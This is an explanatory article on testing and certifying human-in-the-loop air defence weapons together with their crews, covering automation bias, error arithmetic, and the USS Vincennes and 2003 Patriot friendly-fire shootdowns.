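# Testing and certifying human-in-the-loop weapon systems together with their operators

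## What it means to test a weapon together with its operators

A weapon has a human in the loop when it engages a target only after a person approves. Many air defence missiles work this way in at least some modes. A radar and a computer find an object in the sky, classify it and propose an attack, and a soldier or sailor accepts or refuses. Testing such a weapon means measuring how often the weapon and its crew together attack what they should attack and spare what they should spare. Engineers can measure the radar and the software on a range with no crew present, but a commander can't use those measurements alone to predict how many friendly aircraft the weapon will shoot down, because that also depends on what the crew's screens show and how many seconds the crew has to read them.

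A weapon has a human on the loop when it can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the US military's definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop", which depend on the operator's role in choosing the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A missile that steers itself therefore still counts as "in the loop" if a person picked its target. Some weapons can work either way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the modes of Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, with those of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence. The two systems have nearly the same modes. The crew can identify tracks by hand, let the computer identify and nominate targets, or let it fire unless somebody halts it.

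### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a missile battery with its crew in the loop is guarding an airfield, and a friendly jet is returning there with a dead transponder. The jet is hypothetical, but Kahn and colleagues describe weapon systems like this one, as does Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

A radar may show targets that are not there. Weather returns echoes, and Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe "ghost" targets that appear on a Patriot screen when other Patriot batteries operate close by. Operators who know about ghosts can doubt them, but no operator can correct for an object that the radar missed or that a filter removed from the display. Aegis has such a filter, which drops tracks that match preset criteria for clutter.

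The computer builds a track from repeated radar echoes. A track is its record of one detected object, with a number, a position, a speed and an assigned identity. To see that a jet is descending toward a runway, an operator needs the last minute of altitudes as well as the current one. If the screen shows only the current altitude, the operator must remember an earlier reading and subtract while other tracks are waiting.

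Next the computer gives the track an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile. Patriot bases this on location, speed, electronic emissions and identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The jet does not reply. Neither would an enemy, and a fast object heading for a defended airfield without replying fits the rule for "hostile". A person can do most at this step, because an operator may know that a flight is due on this route at this hour, or may be able to reach headquarters by voice, and so have information the software lacks. But the operator must also see that the label rests on a missing reply, because a red symbol alone gives no reason to radio headquarters.

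The computer then ranks the threats and recommends an engagement, and the operator has to decide whether to accept it. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer from the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain that this decision requires situational awareness, which means perceiving the elements of the scene, understanding what they mean, and projecting where they will be shortly. For the jet, the operator must notice the missing reply, realise that a broken transponder would explain it, and foresee that the jet will land in a minute. Cummings and colleagues report that in Patriot's automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject a launch, too little time to resolve a doubtful identity through any other channel.

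If the operator approves, the missile flies toward an intercept point the computer has calculated, receives corrections by radio on the way, and uses its own radar at the end. Any error remaining in the track carries over into the missile's guidance.

### The operator as supervisor

The operator does not aim or steer anything in this sequence. Psychologists call such work supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and occasionally corrects it instead of carrying it out by hand. This is in some ways harder than manual work. Hawley and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that even highly motivated people struggle to keep an effective watch on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Designers also tend to automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which may not form a coherent job. And operators need considerable expertise to know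 what correct behaviour by the machine would look like.

The mode of a weapon system affects how much depends on the operator's attention. The engineer Thomas Sheridan arranged automation on a ten-step scale, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 5 (a human in the loop), the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, so inattention means no launch. At level 6 (a human on the loop), the computer acts unless the operator vetoes within a limited time, so the weapon launches if the operator is distracted.

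In practice, the differences between the rungs can disappear. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, concluded from 35 years' work with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one (quoted in Breaking Defense). Such a crew still presses the button, but doing so no longer adds any information.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alarm sounded. Cummings and colleagues describe a 1999 laboratory study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that found both. People with a reliable monitoring aid made fewer errors than people with none. But when the aid missed an event or recommended the wrong action, error rates rose significantly, even though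 participants had reliable evidence that contradicted it. More reliable automation may make the problem worse. Hawley and colleagues cite a simulated command and control task in which more reliable automation did more damage when it failed.

Much of this evidence comes from civilians and simulators. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which reports an experiment with 236 West Point cadets, describes behavioural research in military settings as limited. So although the direction of the effect is well supported, its size in a real crew under fire is largely a guess.

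### Tests and certificates

Engineers use the term socio-technical system for equipment, people, procedures and organisation considered as one thing that succeeds or fails together. The operator interface is the set of displays, controls, alarms and default settings through which a person understands and directs the weapon. It is where the operator either learns of the jet's missing reply or does not. Joint performance is what the equipment and its crew achieve together, as distinct from the accuracy of either alone.

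Military testing has two main forms, which differ in how much they test the operators along with the weapon. Developmental tests check whether the equipment meets its specification. Operational tests check whether the system works for its purpose under realistic conditions and with typical military users, as US law requires. A weapon commonly goes through both. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, reports that the US Army ran a Limited User Test of new Patriot software at White Sands Missile Range from May 2012 to January 2013 and flew four developmental Patriot missions in fiscal year 2013. A flight mission can show that an interceptor hits a drone target, but it provides little evidence of whether a lieutenant on a night shift would fire at the right object.

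Certificates also differ in what they cover. Certifying equipment means finding that a particular version of the hardware and software meets its requirements. Crew certification is a formal, time-limited finding by evaluators that a crew may operate the weapon. Certifying a unit means finding that the whole battery or ship can carry out its mission, with all its crews, maintenance and links to headquarters.

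One of these findings can become outdated while the others remain valid. After a software update, a crew may still hold a valid certificate for screens that no longer exist. Kahn and colleagues describe an example from cars. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and changed their driver-assistance controls and alerts through an over-the-air update. Drivers received a text summary that they could skip, and no training. Certifying a crew shows only that its members can operate the equipment as it was that day, and it cannot fix a bad design. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) therefore calls for certifying equipment before the Pentagon awards a contract, while the design can still change.

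### A thousand tracks

In a hypothetical example, a battery's computer handles 1,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile. The software wrongly labels 2% of the other 980 as hostile, or about 20 tracks. If operators catch 90% of these errors, about 2 wrongful engagements remain. If a poor display lets them catch only 30%, about 14 remain. Testing the software alone would show the same 2% error rate in both cases and miss the sevenfold difference in wrongful engagements.

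With that 2% error rate, the share of hostile labels that are correct depends on the mix of friendly and hostile tracks. In the example, if the software also recognises all 20 real threats, half of the tracks it marks as hostile are hostile. In a real war, threats can be a much smaller share of the traffic. According to Brookings, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. A sortie is not the same as a track, but as a rough guide, a 2% error rate on 41,000 friendly flights would produce 820 false alarms for nine real attacks, so nearly everything marked hostile would be friendly.

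Operators who can veto false alarms can also veto real threats, letting a missile or a bomber through. People do not always defer to the machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) discusses automation bias alongside "algorithm aversion", and research on the latter shows that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. Suppose a crew is so wary that it refuses nine recommendations in ten, whatever the track. It catches 90% of the false alarms and makes the same 2 wrongful engagements as the crew with the good display, but it also lets 18 of the 20 attackers through. A test that reported only wrongful engagements would rate the two crews equally, so a tester has to count both kinds of error on the same set of tracks. A better display can reduce both, but ordering a crew to be more careful, with nothing else changed, mostly replaces wrongful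 engagements with missed attackers.

There is a trap in the arithmetic as well. The expected number of wrongful engagements is

980 × 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 2,

where 0.10 is the share of *the machine's errors* that the operator misses. It is tempting to put in a different number, the operator's error rate on ordinary tracks, measured in some other exercise. That is legitimate only if the person and the machine go wrong independently, and often they do not. An operator identifying a Patriot track by hand uses location, speed, IFF and electronic emissions, as the comparison by Kahn and colleagues lays out, and the automatic mode uses the same four. Say that half of the 20 false labels come from dead transponders. The operator looks at the same silence, draws the same conclusion and approves all ten. Of the other ten, the operator catches nine. Eleven wrongful engagements remain where the multiplication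 promised two.

Automation bias makes operators even more likely to repeat the machine's errors, because they see its answer before forming their own. A second check is most useful when it uses separate data, such as a flight schedule, a voice call or another sensor. A bill introduced by three members of the US House in July 2026 would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets through a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). It exempts missile defence, where there is least time for such a check. A non-AI source is also not necessarily independent, since it could be a person reading the same faulty sensor.

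### Two claims to test against accidents

Much of the literature on these weapons makes two claims that can be checked against accidents. One is that the operator belongs inside the evaluated system. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a January 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory, asks testers to assess human and machine as one system and warns that testing the machine components alone will fall short. One can reasonably object that crews differ, that tests with crews cost more, and that a manufacturer cannot answer for soldiers it did not train. But if the weapon will never fight without a crew, a test without one evaluates a system that nobody will use, so the objection is a reason to test with several crews and publish the spread of their results.

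The other claim, that failures often lie in the interface and not in the algorithm, is harder to establish, partly because "interface" can be defined broadly enough to cover almost any error. A workable rule is to ask where the correct information was. If the computer had it but the operator could not find or read it in time, the interface failed. If the computer never had it, or calculated it wrongly, the fault lies with the sensors or the software. If the operator had it in plain view and still chose wrongly, the cause may be training, stress or that day's orders. Many accidents will have more than one of these causes.

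*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival account, tracing four military cases back to software development cut off from the people who would use the product. It discusses an earlier Patriot accident in which the computer lost tracking precision after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the machine on that long without a restart. By the rule above, this was a software fault, and a clearer screen would not have corrected the calculation. But the bug mattered because of how soldiers used the weapon, and a test in which a crew ran the computer for as long as crews did in the field would have had a fair chance of exposing it.

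## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending towards the ship. Vincennes carried the Aegis combat system, whose computers recorded the radar data and most of the crew's button presses. Investigators could therefore compare these recordings with what the crew reported, almost second by second.

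The main account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. It includes reviews by two of his superiors, General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three thought the captain had acted reasonably given what he knew, but they disagreed about which errors mattered.

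### What Aegis did and what the crew decided

Aegis built the tracks, shared them with other ships over a data link and sent out IFF queries once a minute. It could also label tracks using rules that the crew had switched on. One rule, which no airliner would trigger, marked unidentified objects above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots as "assumed enemy". The crew had to identify Flight 655 themselves. The radar could not show the aircraft's size, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to distinguish types of aircraft.

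The crew did this work in the ship's combat information centre. An identification supervisor queried contacts and assigned them identities. A tactical information coordinator followed the tracks and reported over an internal voice circuit. An anti-air warfare coordinator worked the console that assigned missiles. A senior officer sat next to the captain, Will Rogers III, and acted as his air adviser. Only Rogers and his tactical action officer had authority to release weapons, and Rogers turned the firing key himself, so the weapon had a human in the loop.

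The crew's four large screens, each 42 inches square, showed a map with a symbol for every track. A small panel on each console listed data for the track the operator had selected, including its altitude, speed and IFF code. A separate box showed IFF replies that the computers had not necessarily matched to any track.

### From take-off to launch

At 06:43 Greenwich time, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at Vincennes's helicopter. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, at 06:47, from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Distances below are in nautical miles.

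| Time | What the computers recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, sending civilian code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; the identification supervisor recalls code 6675 |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 |
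| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air adviser tells headquarters that an F-14 is closing; another officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft) |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | One operator recalls a descent beginning between 25 and 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | One operator recalls 7,700 feet at 15 miles; the air adviser recalls continuous reports of falling altitude |
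| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots; Rogers turns the key five seconds into the minute | The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |
| 06:54:43 | The first missile hits at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | Two operators recall about 7,000 feet at 6 miles |

The crew warned the aircraft nine times by radio, five times on a military distress frequency and four times on the international one. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with his climb, was probably not listening to the international frequency. While others in the room came to believe the aircraft was diving, the sailors at the radios reported a climb. In successive calls they gave its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, all of which matched the computer.

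The crew's report that day gave 7,800 feet as the altitude of the supposed attacker. The figure was a real reading, but Fogarty concluded that it was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreckage fell. Crowe then told the press that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later set out his statement beside Fogarty's findings. Without the tapes, investigators might have had little reason to doubt an account that several honest witnesses shared.

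### Altitude without a trend

The large screens could not show altitude in real time, and Rogers was using his to follow the gunboats. The small panel showed only the current altitude, so he would have had to select the aircraft and compare two readings to see whether it was climbing.

In the Department of Defense report, Fogarty recommended that the Navy reassess the large screens so they could show altitude. Crowe also wanted the Navy to consider adding an "ascending" or "descending" label, and he asked for more work on the displays so a captain could find crucial information without looking back and forth between screens. Neither man claimed that the missing label had caused the false reports.

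Fogarty had simpler explanations for those. The tactical information coordinator may have called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two numbers on his panel. The airliner was at about 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, and the coordinator recalled giving reports every mile from 11 miles in. Somebody who had last heard "eleven thousand" and then heard "eleven, ten, nine" could easily have thought the aircraft was diving. Crist gave the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate that results from reading miles as thousands of feet. The airliner actually climbed nearly 300 feet per mile between 16 miles and the launch. The ship's list of recorded circuits does not include the internal one that carried these reports, so nobody can play them back.

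Whether the interface failed depends on the operator. The computer had the right altitude, but the captain could not see it on the screen he was using, so for him the display failed. The air adviser had the rising altitude on the console in front of him but did not look at it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning sailors he had worked with and trusted. Crist blamed him for not checking. Fogarty noted that the adviser also spoke for the ship on the radio to headquarters, which had made it harder for him to judge the aircraft for himself.

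This is close to the reverse of automation bias. The machine was right, and the people who mattered most believed one another instead.

### A reply from the wrong aircraft

Aegis also recorded the correct IFF code. From take-off to impact, its main computers recorded only code 6760 from the airliner, in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the identification supervisor saw code 1100 in Mode II on his separate box. Mode II is for military aircraft, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using code 1100.

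The box queried a patch of range, called a range gate, rather than a particular aircraft, and the operator had to move the gate by hand. Fogarty's team concluded from the data that the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds while the gate stayed at the airfield. The box therefore kept checking for replies from the airfield as the airliner flew towards the ship. That day's weather had also produced ducting, in which a layer of air near the sea carries radio signals much farther than usual, so a reply from a parked military aircraft could have reached Vincennes.

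The Department of Defense report presents the misplaced gate as fact, but the identity of the aircraft that replied is still a guess. Fogarty suggested a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14 on the ground. Crist considered a parked aircraft plausible but wrote that the source could not be verified. Fogarty also mentioned a C-130 in flight whose Mode I code, 11, might look like 1100 on the box. But that plane took off at about the time the ship fired its missiles, nearly four minutes too late to explain the announcement of an F-14.

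This is the clearest case of a bad interface among the suspected causes. Two displays gave the same kind of information, but one showed it for an aircraft and the other for a place, and the operator had to remember the difference during a gun battle. Fogarty recommended a setting that would make the gate follow the selected track, and better training on the equipment.

Crowe did not think the error was critical. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could send a civilian code, or none, as Iranian F-4s had done that April. This is a fair point about IFF, but Crowe's argument depends on standing orders that told crews to mark every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was therefore presumed hostile until someone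 found evidence to clear it. Crist wrote that his command would correct that guidance.

The reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude reports influenced Rogers, who received them in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. Crowe thought it unlikely that they determined his decision. Crist wrote that the final report may have been pivotal. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on computer-generated information.

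### The reused track number

Later authors have put more weight on the change and reuse of the airliner's track number, which Fogarty recorded but did not count as a cause. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which had detected it separately, sent it over the data link as 4131. At 06:48 the computers matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later the British warship HMS Manchester used 4474 on the link for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

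According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked for an update on track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a US Navy jet but not of the airliner. The tapes give this account some support. At 06:52 someone at a console selected 4474 for five seconds, and the aircraft displayed was flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots, yet several of the crew remembered speeds of 445 or 450.

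This explanation has difficulties too. The other aircraft was above 11,000 feet, so it cannot be the source of the crew's figure of 7,800, and the same panel would have shown it 110 miles away. The tactical information coordinator remembered the change of number, so at least one man knew about it. Investigators could not extract data from the command consoles, including the captain's, so nobody can check which number Rogers called up. The question of "another player on the stage" was still in the subtitle of *The Vicennes incident*, an article written more than five years afterwards.

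Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover" because 4131 had never stood for two aircraft at once. Even if he was correct, the later theory can still be true, because a person who remembered the old number would have got the wrong aircraft although the link worked properly throughout. An engineer who tested the link for duplicate numbers would have passed it, and only a test with people using the numbers under pressure could have shown the problem.

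### "As designed"

Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that it functioned as designed. When parts of his findings leaked, Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators. But the design included an IFF range gate that did not follow a moving target, and Fogarty's report also recommended changes to the equipment.

A check after the shootdown also found faults in the IFF antenna that could have allowed stray detections, although the data suggested the faults had little effect. The internal voice circuit was a more obvious problem. More people had joined it than the ship's procedures provided for, its quality fell, and the crew had to keep switching to another circuit.

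The recorded button presses show how awkward the consoles could be in a crisis. One operator pressed the button requesting a radar to guide the missiles more than 20 times before the anti-air warfare coordinator completed the authorisation. The coordinator, whom Crist described as inexperienced and qualified only through on-the-job training, kept pressing "engage" while the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. The report does not connect these presses with the misidentification, and they made little difference to the result, but the coordinator was struggling with his console when he might have been checking the aircraft's altitude.

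Responsibility was hard to assign. According to the Department of Defense papers, Crist issued an administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered him to withdraw it.

### Stress and expectation

The crew had reasons to expect an F-14. Iran had moved at least one to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Crews in the Gulf were also used to challenging military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, US ships there issued 150 challenges, nearly all to military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. Commercial traffic was nonetheless heavy, with at least 1,775 flights passing through Oman's air traffic centre in a single week that July.

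When the track appeared, the identification supervisor looked for independent evidence by checking a list of airline flights, but the list had Flight 655 leaving at 06:20, and it left 27 minutes late. An officer correctly called out "possible COMAIR", and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody pursued the possibility.

Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed with a round inside. Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, though they arrived after the formal hearing had closed. From their analysis, he concluded that the tactical information coordinator seemed to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already believed was happening. The report's term for this is "scenario fulfillment".

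The diagnosis is reasonable, but it was made afterwards and the tapes cannot confirm it. It is also compatible with the mix-up of range and altitude, since someone who expects a dive is more likely to hear one in falling numbers. Three other operators supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe was not sure that they had reached it independently.

### What the crew of USS Sides concluded

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft with less advanced equipment. Its captain, David Carlson, judged it was no threat. According to the Department of Defense report, he relied on how far from Sides the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of military radar signals, and precedent. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Two of his sailors thought the contact was an Iranian airliner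 and remembered telling the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

The Naval History and Heritage Command goes further and says that Carlson assessed the aircraft as a civilian airliner. He did not pass this on, because he knew what the Aegis radar could detect and assumed that the crew of Vincennes had a better picture than his own and had understood it. So trust in the automation did play a part in the accident, but on Carlson's ship.

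Ordinary sensors were enough for Sides to reach the right conclusion about the aircraft. However, Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight toward the ship, so comparing the two ships cannot show how much of the difference came from their displays.

### Preparing Aegis for airliners

Vincennes had the Navy's top readiness ratings when it sailed. Fogarty found the crew adequately trained and considered the air defence team experienced, except for the anti-air warfare coordinator. But the ship had left early and missed part of one fleet exercise and two others that a ship bound for the Gulf would normally have completed. On the way, Rogers moved control of the air picture to the adviser beside him.

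The most relevant exercise took place in the Philippines in May 1988. Seventeen US Air Force and Marine aircraft played the attackers, and the Vincennes crew had to pick them out from other military planes and the normal air traffic around Clark Air Base. However, the crew sorted friend from enemy mainly through Mode IV, an encrypted IFF code that US forces use. Neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner off Bandar Abbas would have answered it.

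Exercises like this are training, so they are only indirect evidence of how the Navy had tested Aegis. Crowe described the shootdown as one of the Navy's first experiences with Aegis under battle conditions. Fogarty wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed primarily for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach farther and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. He recommended that crews train among civilian aircraft, real or simulated. In live missile exercises, for example, some of the incoming drones could fly like airliners, with the proper codes, close to the simulated attackers. A crew could then fail the exercise by firing at a simulated airliner as well as by not firing at an attacker.

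### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

Fogarty and Crist also wanted research, and Crist proposed that the Navy test how stress affects the crews of ships like Vincennes and build measures of human performance into its battle simulations. The Office of Naval Research later sponsored a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace it to Vincennes and to USS Stark, the frigate that an Iraqi aircraft hit by mistake in 1987. Stark's crew had not fired, so a programme that only made crews slower to shoot would have addressed the Vincennes accident but made another like Stark's more likely.

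The researchers used a laboratory with six workstations that simulated an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. To evaluate new displays, pairs of people acted as captain and tactical action officer, while most of the training experiments used teams of three or five. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, first tested the existing systems in intense peacekeeping scenarios in coastal waters, much like the situation Rogers had faced. They found that these systems did not serve experienced decision makers well, which counts against the idea that Vincennes merely had a weak crew.

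They then built a prototype display with six modules, based on two ideas about how experienced people decide. In recognition-primed decisions, an officer matches a situation to a familiar pattern and acts on it. In explanation-based reasoning, which suits unclear cases, the officer builds a story that accounts for the evidence and then has to notice what does not fit. The crew of Vincennes built a story but did not notice the evidence that did not fit. At 06:53 their own system had data showing a steady climb, a civilian code, a position inside the airway and no military radar signals. A display could have set those facts beside the F-14 label using only information the ship already had.

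The programme's researchers later reported that both the new display and the training improved performance under stress. The display result is a kind of evidence that the accident could not provide. In a simulator, an experimenter can show the same tracks on an old screen and a new one, so if officers do better with the new one, the sensors cannot be the reason. Improvement under those conditions means that part of the earlier error came from how the system presented its data.

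It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a ship. The prototype combined data as well as rearranging it, so the comparison covers some new software as well as a new layout. Its designers also helped evaluate it. The pairs who tried it played the two most senior people in the room, whereas the false reports on Vincennes started with more junior crew and were passed on by voice. A better screen would have let Rogers catch the mistake only if he had looked away from the gunboats. Training has to address the remaining problems, such as who questions a report that changes at the last moment.

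Simulated stress is a further problem. In one experiment with tactical teams, training significantly changed their performance, but the experimenters could not show conclusively that the level of stress they applied had any effect. Stress may matter less than the Navy's doctors supposed, or a laboratory may not be able to produce enough of it. The programme's last experiment combined the display with the training, as a fleet would. To show which was responsible for an improvement, it would also have had to test each one alone.

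## The Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft, 2003

In 1988, the Vincennes crew relied on what they told each other about the airliner's altitude, although the ship's computers had it right. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot crews twice accepted a computer's incorrect label and shot down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. On 24 March, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking it.

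There is less public evidence than for Vincennes because the Army's inquiries and the full Defense Science Board report are classified. The public sources are mainly official summaries and the writings of John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns and quotes some phrases from the classified papers.

### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot's computer has to decide what type of object each track is, a step engineers call classification, as well as whose it is. The types include aircraft, cruise missiles, tactical ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and are therefore especially dangerous to a Patriot battery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, explains that the computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile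 and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. A failed transponder can therefore make a friendly aircraft look like a missile as well as like an enemy.

In 2003 this label largely determined whether a battery would fire. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, although crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A crew therefore had little reason to fire at a jet that the computer labelled an aircraft, but could fire at it immediately if the computer labelled it a missile.

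Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, and its automatic mode puts one on the loop. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that his company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, hesitating would have been worse than hitting the wrong object. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where objects are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode also gave crews few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

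When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because people cannot approve each step of intercepting a ballistic missile fast enough. The Pentagon then spent $3 billion to improve Patriot's ability to track and destroy such missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but writes that the Army was too pleased with the system's performance to grow more cautious.

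### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 02:48 local time it had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew fired and hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

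The British inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, and it listed eight contributory factors. One was the software's classification rules, which were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A jet descending towards its base fitted these rules. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Tighter rules could miss a weapon that intelligence officers had not heard about, but the summary does not cover this risk. According to the summary, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the error might have lasted only moments if the crew had held their fire.

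The crew had almost nothing to check the label against, because IFF had failed and the battery lacked its communications equipment. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis based largely on the published reports, explains that a working data link would normally have delivered the codes, along with identifications from other radars. Without it, the crew had to obtain the codes some other way and type them in.

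McCarthy describes Mode 1 as a double check on Mode 4, but it may have added little that night. The inquiry considered a power supply failure the most likely reason the Tornado's transponder did not respond. If the whole transponder had lost power, it could not have answered in Mode 1 either. A proper link to headquarters would have been more valuable, because someone with the wider air picture could have recognised a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

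Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft neither reported ZG710 nor logged a fault. There is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query during the mission, and apparently nobody noticed. The navigator checked the switches at the right times, but some power failures did not set off the cockpit warning. The RAF had procedures for returning without IFF, but these could not help a crew who did not know that theirs had failed. The planners of the approach route had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

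The display is harder to assess because the inquiry's summary does not describe what the crew saw on the screen besides a symbol showing how the computer had classified the object. The inquiry did not name the display as a contributory factor. A warning such as "no Mode 1 codes loaded" beside the symbol might have made the crew more doubtful, but it would not have identified the object.

Training and procedure made the crew more likely to fire. The Ministry of Defence writes that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The Register (2004) quotes a slightly different criticism, of "inexperienced US troops". The inquiry also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

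The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British summary gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. They may be measuring from different moments. The difference matters because a minute is long enough for a crew with a working voice link to ask headquarters a question, but in ten seconds they could do little more than decide whether to believe the screen.

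US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The failed transponder explains why Patriot hit this Tornado instead of another one, but not why a battery was on duty with only one means of recognising friendly aircraft.

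### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile and damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried Central Command's first account, issued the next day. The Defense Science Board later wrote that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system.

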